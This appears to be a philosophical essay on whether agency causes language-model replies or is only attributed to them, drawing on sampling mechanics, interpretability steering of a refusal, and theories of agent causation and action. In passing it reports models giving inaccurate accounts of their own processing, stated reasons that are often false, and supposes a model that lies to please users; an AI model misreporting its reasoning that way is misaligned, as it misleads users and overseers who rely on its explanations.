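# Whether agency causes what language models say or is attributed to them

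## How a reply is produced, and what it means to call agency a cause or an attribution

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then use to write replies to people. Many users and quite a few researchers describe those replies as the actions of an agent, something that wants, decides and intends. People disagree about what this description refers to. The agent could be a basic cause of the words, or a cause made up of simpler states inside the network. Or agency could be only a description that observers apply to the system, one that plays no part in producing the words.

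In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and told it to answer in one word. The name is obscure. The reply was an apology, with the stated reason that the model could not find "a definitive record of a sports figure named Michael Batkin". This wording suggests that a search had taken place, though the model had no records to search.

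Asked why a chatbot said it did not know something, a user would probably answer that it did not know and preferred to admit it, while an engineer could answer with a very long list of multiplications. These may be rival explanations or the same explanation in two vocabularies. To tell which, we need to know how the chatbot produced the reply.

### From scores to words

An LLM reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes reply generation as a loop. Software places any developer instructions before the user's question and splits the combined text into tokens. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and each layer of the network transforms these lists in turn. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The network then outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, since any of them could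 come next.

A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature, then

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose the Batkin reply could begin with only three tokens, "I" (as in "I apologize"), "Tennis" and "Golf", with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A lower temperature would make "I" more likely, and a higher one would bring the three probabilities closer together.

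| First token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tennis | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Golf | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would leave the probabilities unchanged. An apology can therefore become more likely because something raised the score for "I" or because something lowered the scores for the sports.

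The software then samples a token, using a random number to pick one in proportion to the probabilities. Output selection consists of assigning the probabilities and sampling from them. The software adds this token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating the process until it picks a special token that ends the reply.

With these scores, the same network, reading the same question and computing the same activations, would name a sport in about one run out of three. Anyone who credits an agent with the refusal therefore has to say whether the agent set the odds or made the draw, and the draw is the work of a random number generator. Nor does any single step select the reply as a whole. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. (Activations at an early step may still carry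 something about words that come much later.)

### Training and the chat format

Developers first pre-train the network on a very large body of text. At each token, an algorithm adjusts the weights, the stored numbers that determine how the network transforms its input, to make the token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not much use for anything else. Lindsey and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Haiku to behave like a base model by leaving out the chat formatting. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". The same weights had produced the apology when the text around the question was different.

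Post-training adapts the base model to conversation, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. The first, instruction tuning, trains the network on written pairs of request and response to predict the response. The second, preference alignment, uses two candidate responses to the same prompt, one of which people or another model have marked as better, and makes that one more likely relative to the other. The last, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reinforces responses that a program verifies as correct, such as answers to mathematics problems.

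In one of their examples of preference data, a parent who is going out to a movie asks the assistant to chat with a daughter at home while posing as the parent. In the rejected response, the assistant cheerfully agrees and asks for the girl's name. In the preferred one, it says, "I'm not willing to behave so dishonestly." Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to say it is unwilling when it gets such requests, whatever else the training does inside the network. The sentence alone is therefore weak evidence of an unwilling agent, but it is hardly evidence against one, since the same training might have instilled something that works as unwillingness.

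Moral reasons are common in models' replies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies how a range of models responded to requests in categories such as violent crime. The models gave ethical reasons in 70% of refusals, cited policy in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%, and gave no reason in the other 23%.

In a chat, the network receives one long text. It opens with a system prompt, which holds instructions the user normally does not see, and markers show where each speaker's turn begins. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a simple version. A hidden prefix introduces a conversation between a user and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", so the word "agent" is in the text before the network writes anything. The prefix also includes a few sample questions with answers. The user's question comes next, followed by the agent's name and a colon, which make an answer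 the most likely continuation.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) distinguishes the network that writes a chat model's replies from the Assistant, the character whose turns it writes. That character is one candidate for the agent behind a reply. Shanahan instead distinguishes the bare model from the whole dialogue system around it. This difference can matter in practice. In 2% of the cases in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, an error message indicated that a safety filter had blocked the request, so the system turned the user away without any refusal from the model.

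Jurafsky and Martin say of answering questions and following instructions that "it's all just predicting tokens". This correctly describes the loop that produces a reply. But some people infer that because pre-training rewards prediction, a model only predicts and therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. Post-training also optimises the network for other things, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system came to do. The loop likewise does not settle whether anything in the activations counts as agency.

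### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from activations. Millière and Buckner give the example of grammatical number. A researcher runs the network on many sentences with singular and plural subjects, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about number. But that information may play no role in generating the output, in which case Millière and Buckner call it "epiphenomenal".

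Steering tests this. The researcher changes the activations during a run, for instance by strengthening or erasing a pattern, keeps the weights and the prompt the same, and observes the output. This is an intervention, a change to one factor while others stay fixed, and it justifies claims about causes. In the invented example above, a change that cut the score of "I" from 2 to 0 would lower the probability of an apology from 0.67 to 0.21.

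Lindsey and colleagues split the model's activations into features, patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and used them to steer the Batkin reply. In chats, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default and promotes the apology. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group, while a famous name such as Michael Jordan's activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named sports, including chess, more or less at random.

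This is good evidence that the features matter, but it has some limits. The changes had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activity, and switching on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to produce a refusal in Jordan's case. Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

Steering can also produce the opening of a refusal without producing a decision to decline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies both methods to small models that sometimes decline a question and sometimes make up an answer. In two of them, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, pushing the activations along a single direction made every reply open like a refusal. On Qwen3, only about a third of those openings became full refusals, and the rest of the replies went back to supplying content. On Gemma 2, 87% became full refusals under a strong push and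 30 to 40% under a weaker one.

### Three claims about agency

The word "agency" needs some content before anyone can ask whether it causes anything. Marks and colleagues use it roughly for a combination of three things: preferring some futures to others, working out what different actions would lead to, and acting so as to bring the preferred outcome about. Given some such notion, a person who puts the Batkin reply down to an agent could be making any of these claims:

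1. The agency is a causal primitive: an agent produced the reply, and this causing does not break down into causation by activations, weights and text.
2. The agency is a derived cause: it consists in simpler states of the system, and the reply would have been different, or less likely, had those states been relevantly different.
3. The agency is an attribution: an observer or a community describes the system as an agent, and the description need not name anything that helped to select the tokens.

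Different evidence is relevant to each claim. If claim 1 is true, a complete record of the activations and random draws would still leave out a cause of the reply. Steering could hardly reveal that cause, because it shows only the effects of activations.

To support claim 2, researchers have to find a state that affects the output and give some reason to regard that state as a preference or a decision. Probes and steering are best suited to testing this claim, but they help only with the first step. There is good evidence that the "can't answer" features affect the output, but a state that responds to unfamiliar names and promotes an apology is not obviously a preference about the future.

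Whether Claim 3 is true depends on facts about observers and on how well their descriptions work. The best-known similar idea is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent.

Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, but claims 2 and 3 could be, because the pattern that observers describe as a decision might also be a pattern in the activations that the output depends on.

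### "Derivative" and "after the fact"

Someone who calls a chatbot's agency derivative could mean either claim 2 or claim 3, because the word has two senses. In the first sense, a derivative thing is made up of simpler facts. A traffic jam consists only of vehicles standing close together on a road, but it would exist even if nobody noticed it, and it can delay an ambulance. In the second sense, a derivative thing depends on an observer. The stars of the Plough exist whether or not anyone looks at them, but they count as a plough only because people on Earth see one.

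We can tell which sense is meant by imagining different observers of the same run, with the same weights, prompt, activations and random draws. If changing the observers could change whether there is agency, the agency is observer-dependent. If it couldn't, the most we can say is that the agency consists of simpler facts, and the traffic jam example illustrates why that doesn't by itself show that agency is not a cause.

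Millière and Buckner report Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's view that LLM outputs are "derivatively meaningful" because they inherit their meaning from the human writing in the training data. On this view, a reply's meaning depends on the people who wrote the training text, not on whoever reads the reply. A reply could get its meaning this way and still be caused by states inside the network.

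"After the fact" is just as ambiguous. It can mean later in time or not part of the mechanism, and sometimes both are true. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 36 + 59, and when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done so, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its activations instead showed that one pathway approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The explanation came after the answer and did not describe what had produced it.

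The loop separates the two meanings, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. In the Batkin reply, the phrase about finding no record came after "I apologize", so it cannot have caused the apology. But the phrase was already in the text when the network wrote that it could not confidently name a sport, so it may well have helped cause that sentence.

Some models write out reasoning before they reply, but reasoning that comes before a refusal can do little to cause it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines a model that had learned from a larger model's outputs, and finds that the outcome was largely settled at the very start of the written reasoning, so most of the reasoning did little to decide it. Opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to consistently different outcomes, which suggests that the first sentence affected the outcome, though apparently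 not through its meaning alone.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason affects its choice. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had models pick one of several candidates, each with a short profile, and then name one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi added the missing fact to that profile and asked again. In one run with three models, this moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (an odds ratio of 3.57). The effect was not significant after statistical correction with three other models, or with the original three and a longer list of candidates. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact. At best, stated reasons have some influence on some choices, and readers cannot tell which ones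 from the stated reason alone.

The reason given in the Batkin reply came too late to cause the refusal, but it was roughly right about why the refusal happened, except in suggesting that there had been a search. Features for unfamiliar names did help to promote the apology. The user who says that the chatbot preferred to admit its ignorance also speaks after the reply, and that timing is no reason to think there was no preference. If the user had predicted the refusal in the same words, the description would have come before the reply but would still not have affected which tokens were selected, unless the user had typed it into the chat.

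## The agent as an irreducible cause

The idea that an agent can be an irreducible cause comes from the philosophy of human action, where it is called agent causation. Thomas Reid defended a version in the eighteenth century, and Roderick Chisholm, Richard Taylor, Timothy O'Connor and Helen Steward have defended others since. They hold that when a person acts, the person causes something, and that this is not the same as an event in the person, such as the onset of a desire, causing it.

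### Why philosophers have believed it

Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, considers a man who shoots another. If the man is responsible, he could have refrained. But suppose that his beliefs and desires caused the shot, and that he was not responsible for having them. Then he could no more have refrained than a badly built dam could have held back a flood. If nothing caused the shot, nobody is responsible for it either. The remaining option, which Chisholm accepts, is that the man himself, rather than another event, causes some event in the action.

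Chisholm accepts that events cause other events. In an example he borrows from Aristotle, a man moves a stone with a staff. Events in the man's brain cause his muscles to contract, which moves his hand, then the staff, then the stone. But Chisholm holds that the man himself, rather than another event, causes at least one event, presumably in the brain. The man need not know about this event, just as he need not know which air particles he disturbs when he picks up the staff.

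The man's causing this brain event cannot consist in an earlier event, even an act of will, because the cause would then be an event rather than the man. Chisholm accepts that we can say nothing more than that the man caused it. But he argues that causation between events is no clearer, since it is just as hard to say what "B caused A" adds to "B happened and then A happened". Following Reid, he suggests that we get our idea of a cause from our own power to produce effects, so causation by agents may even be the clearer notion.

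This reply is only partly convincing. We can often test whether one event causes another by intervening on the first. But Chisholm holds that the man undergoes no change in causing the brain event, so there is nothing in him to vary. This makes evidence for agent causation very hard to find, though it does not make agent causation impossible.

Chisholm concluded that each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved". O'Connor, in *Agent causation*, prefers "not wholly moved movers". He treats causation by agents and causation by events as two forms of one primitive notion, causal production.

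### The disappearing agent argument

Another argument for agent causation rests on an objection to the standard story of action and does not depend on responsibility. In this story, which goes back to Donald Davidson, an action is a bodily movement that the agent's beliefs and desires both cause and make sense of. Randolph Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"*, quotes David Velleman's complaint that in this story "nobody—that is, no person—does anything". The person is merely the arena in which the story's events take place.

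Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, reconstructs the reasoning with the example of someone who reaches for a cup. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. When someone acts, the agent causes the result of the action, such as the cup's being in the agent's hand.
2. If mental states or events cause that result, the agent does not.
3. According to the standard story, mental states or events do cause it.
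4. So if the standard story is true, the agent does not cause the result, and nobody has really acted.

The first premise fits how we ordinarily talk, and the third just reports the standard story. The second is much easier to doubt. Taylor defended it by pointing out that he was not identical with any event or state that philosophers put forward as the real cause of his act. He inferred that if he made something happen, no such event or state could be its real cause. But a wrecking ball is not identical with its swing, and we can say that the ball broke the wall and that the swing did too. (Whether causes at different levels compete is a general problem, which also arises for minds and brains.)

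Jennifer Hornsby's version avoids this weakness. In *Agency and Actions* (2004), she rejects Taylor's inference. When a tea drinker puts her cup on the table, she causes the cup to be there, and so does the event of her putting it there. She does not also cause her own action, so she does not have to intervene in a chain of events in her brain, as Chisholm's agent does.

Hornsby objects that the standard story contains no actions. The story identifies actions with movements, but a foot's moving is different from someone's moving her foot. Adding more mental states to the movement's causes would not make it something that somebody does.

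Hornsby also points to things people do intentionally without moving, such as leaving a chocolate in the box or letting the telephone ring. There is no movement for a desire to cause, yet we explain the behavior in the usual way. Someone might spoil a show by drugging the lead performer or by failing to turn up, and "she wanted revenge" explains either. Hornsby infers that such explanations are about why a person did something, rather than why an event occurred. This is a good objection to identifying actions with bodily movements, but a weaker one to the broader idea that mental states are causes, because a desire could also explain why no movement took place.

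### The reply that an agent's activity is causation by the right states

Clarke distinguishes the claim that agents cause things, which almost everyone can accept, from the claim that their causing things is fundamental, meaning that it does not consist in causation by events or states. Clarke illustrates the difference with water, which still dissolves sugar even when a chemist explains this in terms of events involving its molecules. Similarly, a supporter of the standard story can say that a person really does cause the cup to be in her hand, and that her causing it consists in certain of her states causing it.

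For a movement to count as an action, the right mental states must cause it in the right way. In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby describes a neuroscientist who intervenes between a man's trying to raise his arm and the arm's going up. The arm rises because he tried, but he did not raise it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can specify the right kind of causal route without already using the notion of action. Hornsby says that the arm must rise through the exercise of the person's capacity to raise it, and admits that this is circular.

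Clarke answers that the reply does not need a general formula, because each case of an agent's causing something could consist in causation by states even if no definition covers all the cases. Hornsby holds that no combination of states and events could amount to someone's doing something.

Clarke's position seems stronger. If causation by things other than agents consists in causation by events, we need a strong reason to make an exception for agents, and the feeling that an account based on events leaves out the agent is not strong enough. Some philosophers, including E. J. Lowe, hold that all causation is fundamentally causation by things. In that case agents are irreducible causes, but so are inanimate things such as water.

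### What the view would require of a language model

An agent can be an irreducible cause of a chatbot's reply only if there is a thing that does the causing. Clarke requires only that such a thing have properties, last through time and undergo change. The hardware meets these conditions, but a user who says that the chatbot preferred to admit its ignorance about Michael Batkin is not talking about a processor, which may be working on many other people's requests at the same moment. The weights are a poor candidate because they normally do not change during a conversation. The Assistant is a character, and it is unclear how a character could have causal powers beyond those of the system that produces its words.

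For a language model to be an irreducible cause of its reply, its causing the reply would have to be something beyond the activations and the sampling. On Chisholm's version of agent causation, at least one event in the run would have to occur without being caused by another event. Chisholm would not have expected to find such an event, because he says that causation among inanimate objects is a relation between events or states of affairs. His main reason for believing in agent causation, that people are responsible for what they do, also applies poorly to language models, which few people hold responsible for anything.

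Other defenders draw the boundary differently, but they usually limit agent causation to persons or animals. Clarke notes that Martine Nida-Rümelin appeals to it only where a subject of experience is active. Hornsby allows that animals exercise capacities of their own. In *Agents and Their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) point out that ordinary speech uses the word "agent" more broadly, as in "cleaning agent". A language model could easily count as an agent in that sense, which also covers substances such as bleach.

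No prominent defender of agent causation appears to have extended it to language models, although a lesser-known defence may exist. Those who deny that models are agents do not necessarily have agent causation in mind either. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires, because their outputs, like a thermometer's reading, are about something only for the people who interpret them, and because models cannot take on commitments as their own. Keshet does not claim that models lack an irreducible causal power, and says that free will does not depend on indeterminism.

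### Running the same reply again

The way random numbers are generated for sampling also makes the view harder to defend. They normally come from a program that calculates a sequence from a starting value, called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence.

In the invented Batkin example, at a temperature of 1, the software can lay the three probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, so that a random number below 0.67 selects "I", one from 0.67 to 0.91 selects "Tennis", and anything higher selects "Golf". If the seed first yields 0.40, the reply will begin with "I" every time the software runs with that seed. The seed also fixes each later random number used in the reply.

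On ordinary servers, a fixed seed is not quite enough to make a model's output repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that seeding controls the sampling but not the arithmetic. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that a model's replies can vary even without random sampling. The researchers gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always takes the highest-scoring token. They got 80 different replies. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This difference came from the changing load on the server, though it could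 be mistaken for an agent's whim. When the researchers made the arithmetic independent of the batch, the group of requests processed together, all 1,000 replies were identical.

That experiment involved no sampling, but the same can be done for sampled replies. *CoRun* (2026) describes a server that keeps the arithmetic constant and ties the random numbers to each request, regardless of its position in the batch.

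When the weights, the input, the seed and the arithmetic of a run are all fixed, together they determine the reply. If an agent were a further cause of the reply, it could not have made the reply different, so there seems to be nothing left for the agent to determine.

This is close to decisive against Chisholm's version, because he needs an event that no other event causes, and the run doesn't contain one. It is at least as strong against Steward's version. Clarke quotes her description of actions as "agents' settlings of hitherto unsettled questions", but no question about the reply is unsettled once this run has started.

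### What a defender could say

One answer is that an irreducible cause can still be determined. Clarke lists Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin among the philosophers who combine agent causation with compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world. He adds that Derk Pereboom has argued that fundamental agent causation is compatible with determinism. On this view, the agent caused the reply even though it was bound to cause exactly that reply.

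This stops the fixed-seed case from refuting the view, but it gives us no reason to believe in the agent, since we would see the same reply without one. For people, Reid and Pereboom can appeal to the experience of acting. A model's statement that it decided something is much weaker evidence, because models learn to write from people who talk that way. Models' accounts of their own processing can also be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it explained how it had added two numbers.

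A defender could also say that the objection applies equally to humans. If physics is deterministic, the same brain in the same surroundings would produce the same action every time, leaving nothing for the person to settle. This is a fair point against anyone who applies the test only to machines, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is an irreducible cause. We could just as well respond by giving up agent causation for people. The evidence also differs between the two cases, because nobody has ever rerun a person from the same starting state. Chisholm can therefore maintain that human brains leave some actions undetermined, unlike a computer with a fixed seed.

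If the random numbers came from physical noise instead of a seed, earlier events might leave the reply open, and perhaps an agent could determine it. But over many runs, "I" would still come up about 67% of the time. An agent with its own reasons would have to either match those frequencies by coincidence or depart from them in a way that engineers could measure.

Clarke describes a related difficulty for human beings. Two possible worlds could be exactly alike until a person makes a decision, and she could decide differently in each. Even if she is the irreducible cause of her decision in both, the difference between them still looks like luck. Keshet similarly writes that randomness in sampling "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

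The most promising answer is probably one modelled on Hornsby. She would reject the search for a gap in the model's run that an agent could fill, because she thinks an agent is not one more item in a sequence of events. A complete record of the events in a human brain would not show a person doing anything either. This answer works equally well whether or not the model's reply is determined. But Hornsby begins with human beings, who we already know do things, and asks what an account of their actions must include. With a language model, it is disputed whether there is anyone who does things. If she is right, a full record of activations could not settle that dispute, and a defender would need some other reason to think there is such an agent.

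## Agency as causation by a system's internal states

Clarke suggests that a person's causing something consists in certain of her states causing it, which raises the question of which states. Davidson gave the classic answer in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, usually a desire, towards acts of some kind and believes that her act is of that kind. For example, she flips the switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it.

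Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons make sense of actions but do not cause them. Davidson replied that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a guest leaves a party early. She wants to sleep, and she also wants to avoid a former boss who has just arrived. Either desire would make sense of her leaving. If she left only because she wanted to sleep, something has to make that true. Davidson's proposal implies that it is true because the desire to sleep caused her to leave and the other desire did not.

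This applies to chatbots too, since it is easy to think of reasons that would fit a reply. The apology about Michael Batkin fits a desire to be honest about as well as it fits a desire to seem modest. On Davidson's view, neither desire explains the apology unless the model had that desire and it helped produce the words.

### Causes that work in the wrong way

A desire can cause behaviour and make sense of it without making it an action. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the loosening and would make sense of it, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson despaired of saying in general what kind of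 causal chain makes behaviour an action.

A common suggestion is that the states must guide the behaviour, so that if the goal had required a different movement, the behaviour would have changed to serve it. If the rope ran through a clamp that opened when squeezed, a climber who meant to drop the man would squeeze it, but the unnerved climber's hands would still go slack. This rules out the climber's case, but Hornsby's interfering neuroscientist is harder to rule out, because he could make a man's arm do whatever the man was trying to do.

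Deviant chains are a practical problem for research on language models. Suppose the activations that represent the goal of not misleading the user happen to overlap with activations that make the model more likely to output "sorry". Strengthening the goal state would produce more apologies, some of which would suit the goal, but the model would apologise just as readily when an apology was misleading. To rule this out, a researcher would have to vary the situation as well as the state, and check whether the output changes as the goal requires.

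### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model with beliefs and desires would need both internal representations of the world and dispositions to act on them.

For representation, they take five conditions from different philosophical theories and argue that language models satisfy them all:

- Internal states carry information about the world.
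- These states affect what the system does.
- They combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They came to carry this information through some process of selection, which for a language model is training.

The condition about effects matters most here. Part of their evidence comes from a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. When researchers edited the model's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed.

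But something can represent the world without wanting anything, as a street map does. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's account, on which a person desires something when she is disposed to act in ways that would usually bring it about if her beliefs were true. They are much less sure that language models have such dispositions.

One worry about treating a language model as an agent is that it can only produce text. They give this little weight, since a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. They take instability more seriously. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to see its outputs as different means to the same end.

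Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two answers. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent (David Chalmers has explored a similar idea), so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or perhaps a single steady goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and the model often says things it does not believe. Appealing to a hidden goal is risky, because almost any set of outputs fits some hidden goal if we allow enough lying. The idea of separate agents is more promising, provided that behaviour within one conversation is stable. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest testing how consistent models' strategies in games remain when the prompt changes.

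Coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs, look more like Stalnaker's believers. They break a task into parts, run tests and change the plan when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still see grounds for doubt and leave the question open, because the user sets the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training seems to produce competing tendencies instead of an ordered set of goals. The origin of the goal seems to matter least. When an employee fixes a bug because her manager asked her to, the goal came from her manager, but it still explains what she types. The competing tendencies are a bigger problem for a causal theory, because there may be no single state that functions as a desire.

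Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think the case is stronger for programs that wrap a language model in a memory and a planning routine. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each character has a file of sentences recording its background, goals and observations, and the program feeds the important sentences to a language model, which writes a plan for the day. One character, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

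Here the candidate for a desire is a sentence that anyone can read, and a researcher could delete it to see what changes. It is less clear that the sentence is a desire. A note on the fridge that says "buy milk" gets milk bought only if somebody is disposed to act on such notes, so we can ask the same question again about whatever makes the language model follow the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the desire belongs to the whole program, and that the model's tendency to follow the file is one of its working parts. (They also point out that Davidson held an interpretivist view of belief. He combined the claim that beliefs cause actions with the claim that having beliefs is a matter of being interpretable in the right way.)

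In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief or the details of the computation. They argue that answering questions suggests knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and acting involves intention, and they conclude that models have knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

This argument depends on its starting observations being literally true. "It looked for a record and found none" might have seemed an equally plain description of the Batkin reply, but it was false. Cappelen and Dever can fairly say that one false description does not discredit the rest, but a sceptic may accept only that a chatbot answers questions in the sense that a calculator does. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not identify which states are the beliefs or show that they caused a particular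 reply. The party guest, for example, really did want to avoid her boss, but that desire did not cause what she did.

### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2024) proposes that free will requires three things. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

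List calls a mental state a difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it with that state in other, similar circumstances. His example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention to vote "yes" is a difference-making cause because his arm would have stayed down without it, and would still have gone up with it if conditions had been slightly different.

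We can apply List's condition to the Batkin reply by treating the "can't answer" features as the relevant state. When researchers suppressed them by turning up the "known answer" features, the model started guessing sports, which supports the claim that it would not have refused without the "can't answer" features. But the claim that the model would always apologise in that state is false, because with sampling the same activations can also lead it to name a sport. List's condition would have to say "would probably". This is a sensible change, but it means that the state determines only how likely a reply is.

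The condition about alternatives seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a run with a fixed seed can produce only one reply. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. A description of a system's goals and beliefs leaves out the seed and the rounding of numbers, so it is compatible with several replies, and at that level the system could have replied differently. That is a reasonable account of what we normally mean by having options, but on its own it is very easy to meet, since a rough description of a roulette wheel also leaves open where the ball will land. Whether List's answer supports agency in a language model therefore depends almost entirely on whether goals and beliefs are the right terms in which to describe the model.

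List's test is whether describing a system in terms of agency and choice explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. A thermostat fails because we can explain it just as well as a simple device. A chess computer also fails, because a rule that maps each position to the next explains its play without mentioning choice. But List would apply the language of choice to an AI system so complex that other explanations were practically infeasible. The difficulty is that better tools for studying activations might make a mechanical explanation feasible, and it would be odd if inventing such a tool removed the system's agency. List can avoid this result because he allows that explanatory success may be only evidence of agency, as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists. Agency would then have to consist in some fact about the system, such as its meeting the condition of causal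 control.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size may block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. Researchers can test this definition by experiment.

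Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that p is 0.25 and the mouse usually slips. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. The same happens if the ice stays as it was and someone moves the cheese so that q is 0.1.

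An experimenter can use such changes to find out what a system's goal is. The changes have to last long enough for the mouse to learn about them, because an unannounced change in a single trial would show nothing about its policy. If the policy responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, both matter to the mouse, but perhaps in different ways. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a shorter account by the same team, explains how to distinguish a means from a goal. If the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's position and getting the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. The cheese has no further effect to cut, so the experimenter can identify it as the goal.

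The definition also correctly excludes the unnerved climber's slackening grip as an exercise of agency. His hands would have gone slack even if squeezing would have dropped the other man, so the slackening did not adapt to its effects.

Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. They count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies are frozen after training.

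A chatbot's weights are frozen as well, but it may still adapt to new information in the text it receives. Suppose a chatbot controls the heater by writing "on" or "off", and an engineer swaps the two commands. If nothing in the text reveals the swap, the chatbot will keep writing "on" in a cold room, like the thermostat. If somebody mentions the swap in the chat, or if the chatbot receives temperature readings that keep falling, a capable model will probably start writing "off".

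The chatbot's policy has changed if the policy is how it responds to a cold room in this conversation. It has not changed if the policy is the function from all the text to the next token, because the weights fix that function and it already covered this case. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they usually adapt when suitably informed, for instance in words, so it would be unfair not to let the chatbot be informed in the same way. Still, the answer depends on how the person drawing up the causal model defines the policy. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires people to label by hand which variables are rules and which are ordinary events, and that it gives only a yes or no. Both points matter for the chatbot, which adapts to some changes in some conversations.

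The Batkin reply is different again, because the conversation contained no information about what an apology or a guess would lead to. The adaptation that explains the apology may have happened in training, before the user typed anything. If the developers had rewarded confident guesses, the model would probably have guessed. By this definition, the agent behind the apology could be the model together with its training process.

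### Whether an agent has to sustain itself

The accounts so far disagree about which internal states matter, but under all of them a machine could in principle be an agent. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) accept that agency is a real source of behaviour but argue that language models do not have it. They grant that models easily count as agents if thinking is the processing of representations, but they reject that theory and base their account of agency on living things.

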